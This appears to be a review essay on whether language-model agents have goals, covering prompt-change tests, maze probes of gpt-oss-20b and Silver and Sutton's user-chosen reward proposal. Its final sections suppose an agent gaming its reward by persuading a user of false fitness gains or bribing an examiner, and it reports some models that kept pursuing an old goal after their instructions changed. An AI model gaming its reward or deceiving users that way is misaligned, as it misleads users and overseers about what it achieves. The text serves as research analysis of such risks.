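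In a further test, they let each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then edited the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, without retraining. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, though the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. As with a rat that fails a devaluation test, it is hard to say why a model kept going. It may not have detected the change, or it may have detected it but given more weight to its earlier actions.

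These experiments don't establish whether any of the models has an internal goal. Arike and colleagues say they make no claims about internal states. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals can help predict what it will do.

### Looking for the goal inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of a model's activations. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

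When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

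The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The best probes identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. On average, about 58 percent of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

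After the model had reasoned about its move, the maps reconstructed by the probes were less accurate, but a probe could predict its next move 66 percent of the time, up from 42 percent before. Longer plans were difficult to detect. The best result for predicting five moves in a row was 7.3 percent, compared with the 0.1 percent expected from guessing.

This is closer to a test for an internal goal, but it doesn't show that the model has one. The model would have had to track the position of the goal square even if the prompt had told it to avoid that square. To find out whether this information guided the model's choices, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing them in a single layer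 at the positions where their probes had worked had no effect. The edits to the Sokoban agent's plans gave much clearer evidence of what guided that agent's behaviour.

Some sceptics would want more evidence than a successful edit. The philosopher Grindrod has argued that a language model's words can refer to things, because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that this leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally, and concludes that there is no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. Requiring intentional use sets a higher standard than the one for an internal goal, which a rat can meet even if no one has shown that it forms intentions as people do.

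### Letting the user choose the reward

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes a way to combine goals stated in words with learning from reward. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years from the results of their actions, using "grounded" rewards from the environment, such as exam results or a person's heart rate. They acknowledge that maximising one such measure wouldn't produce an assistant that users could direct towards any goal they chose.

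Their solution is to base the reward on the user's goal. If a user says "improve my fitness", a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a single number, which the agent would learn to increase. Further training would then adjust the network to improve the user's feedback. For example, if the network gave too much weight to steps and the user complained of exhaustion, it could learn to give more weight to sleep.

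Rewarding the agent while people use it answers Sutton's complaint that nothing counts as the right thing to say. It would also let the agent discover things the request doesn't contain, such as which exercises work for a particular user.

But the proposal doesn't explain how a reward number comes to represent what the user asked for. Before the user has given any feedback, the network has to connect fitness with heart rate and sleep rather than, say, the number of gym memberships the user has bought. That requires understanding the request, and the reward can't supply this understanding because it depends on it. Sutton could accept this and still say that the agent gets its goal from the reward, and that language only selects which reward to use.

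Feedback can adjust the network's interpretation, but it may also change the goal. Silver and Sutton say one could view the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward. The agent would then maximise the user's reported satisfaction, which it might increase by persuading the user that they were getting fitter. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes strongly disputes that the proposal would make an AI reliably pursue what its users want.

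Silver and Sutton respond to such concerns by arguing that people could correct a bad reward gradually, as they do when they notice someone gaming a target. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Suppose a user asks for help with Spanish and the agent's reward is the user's exam results. The agent could raise the results by teaching Spanish or by bribing the examiner. The user could change the reward after finding out about the bribe, but would probably give the agent good feedback if they saw only the results.
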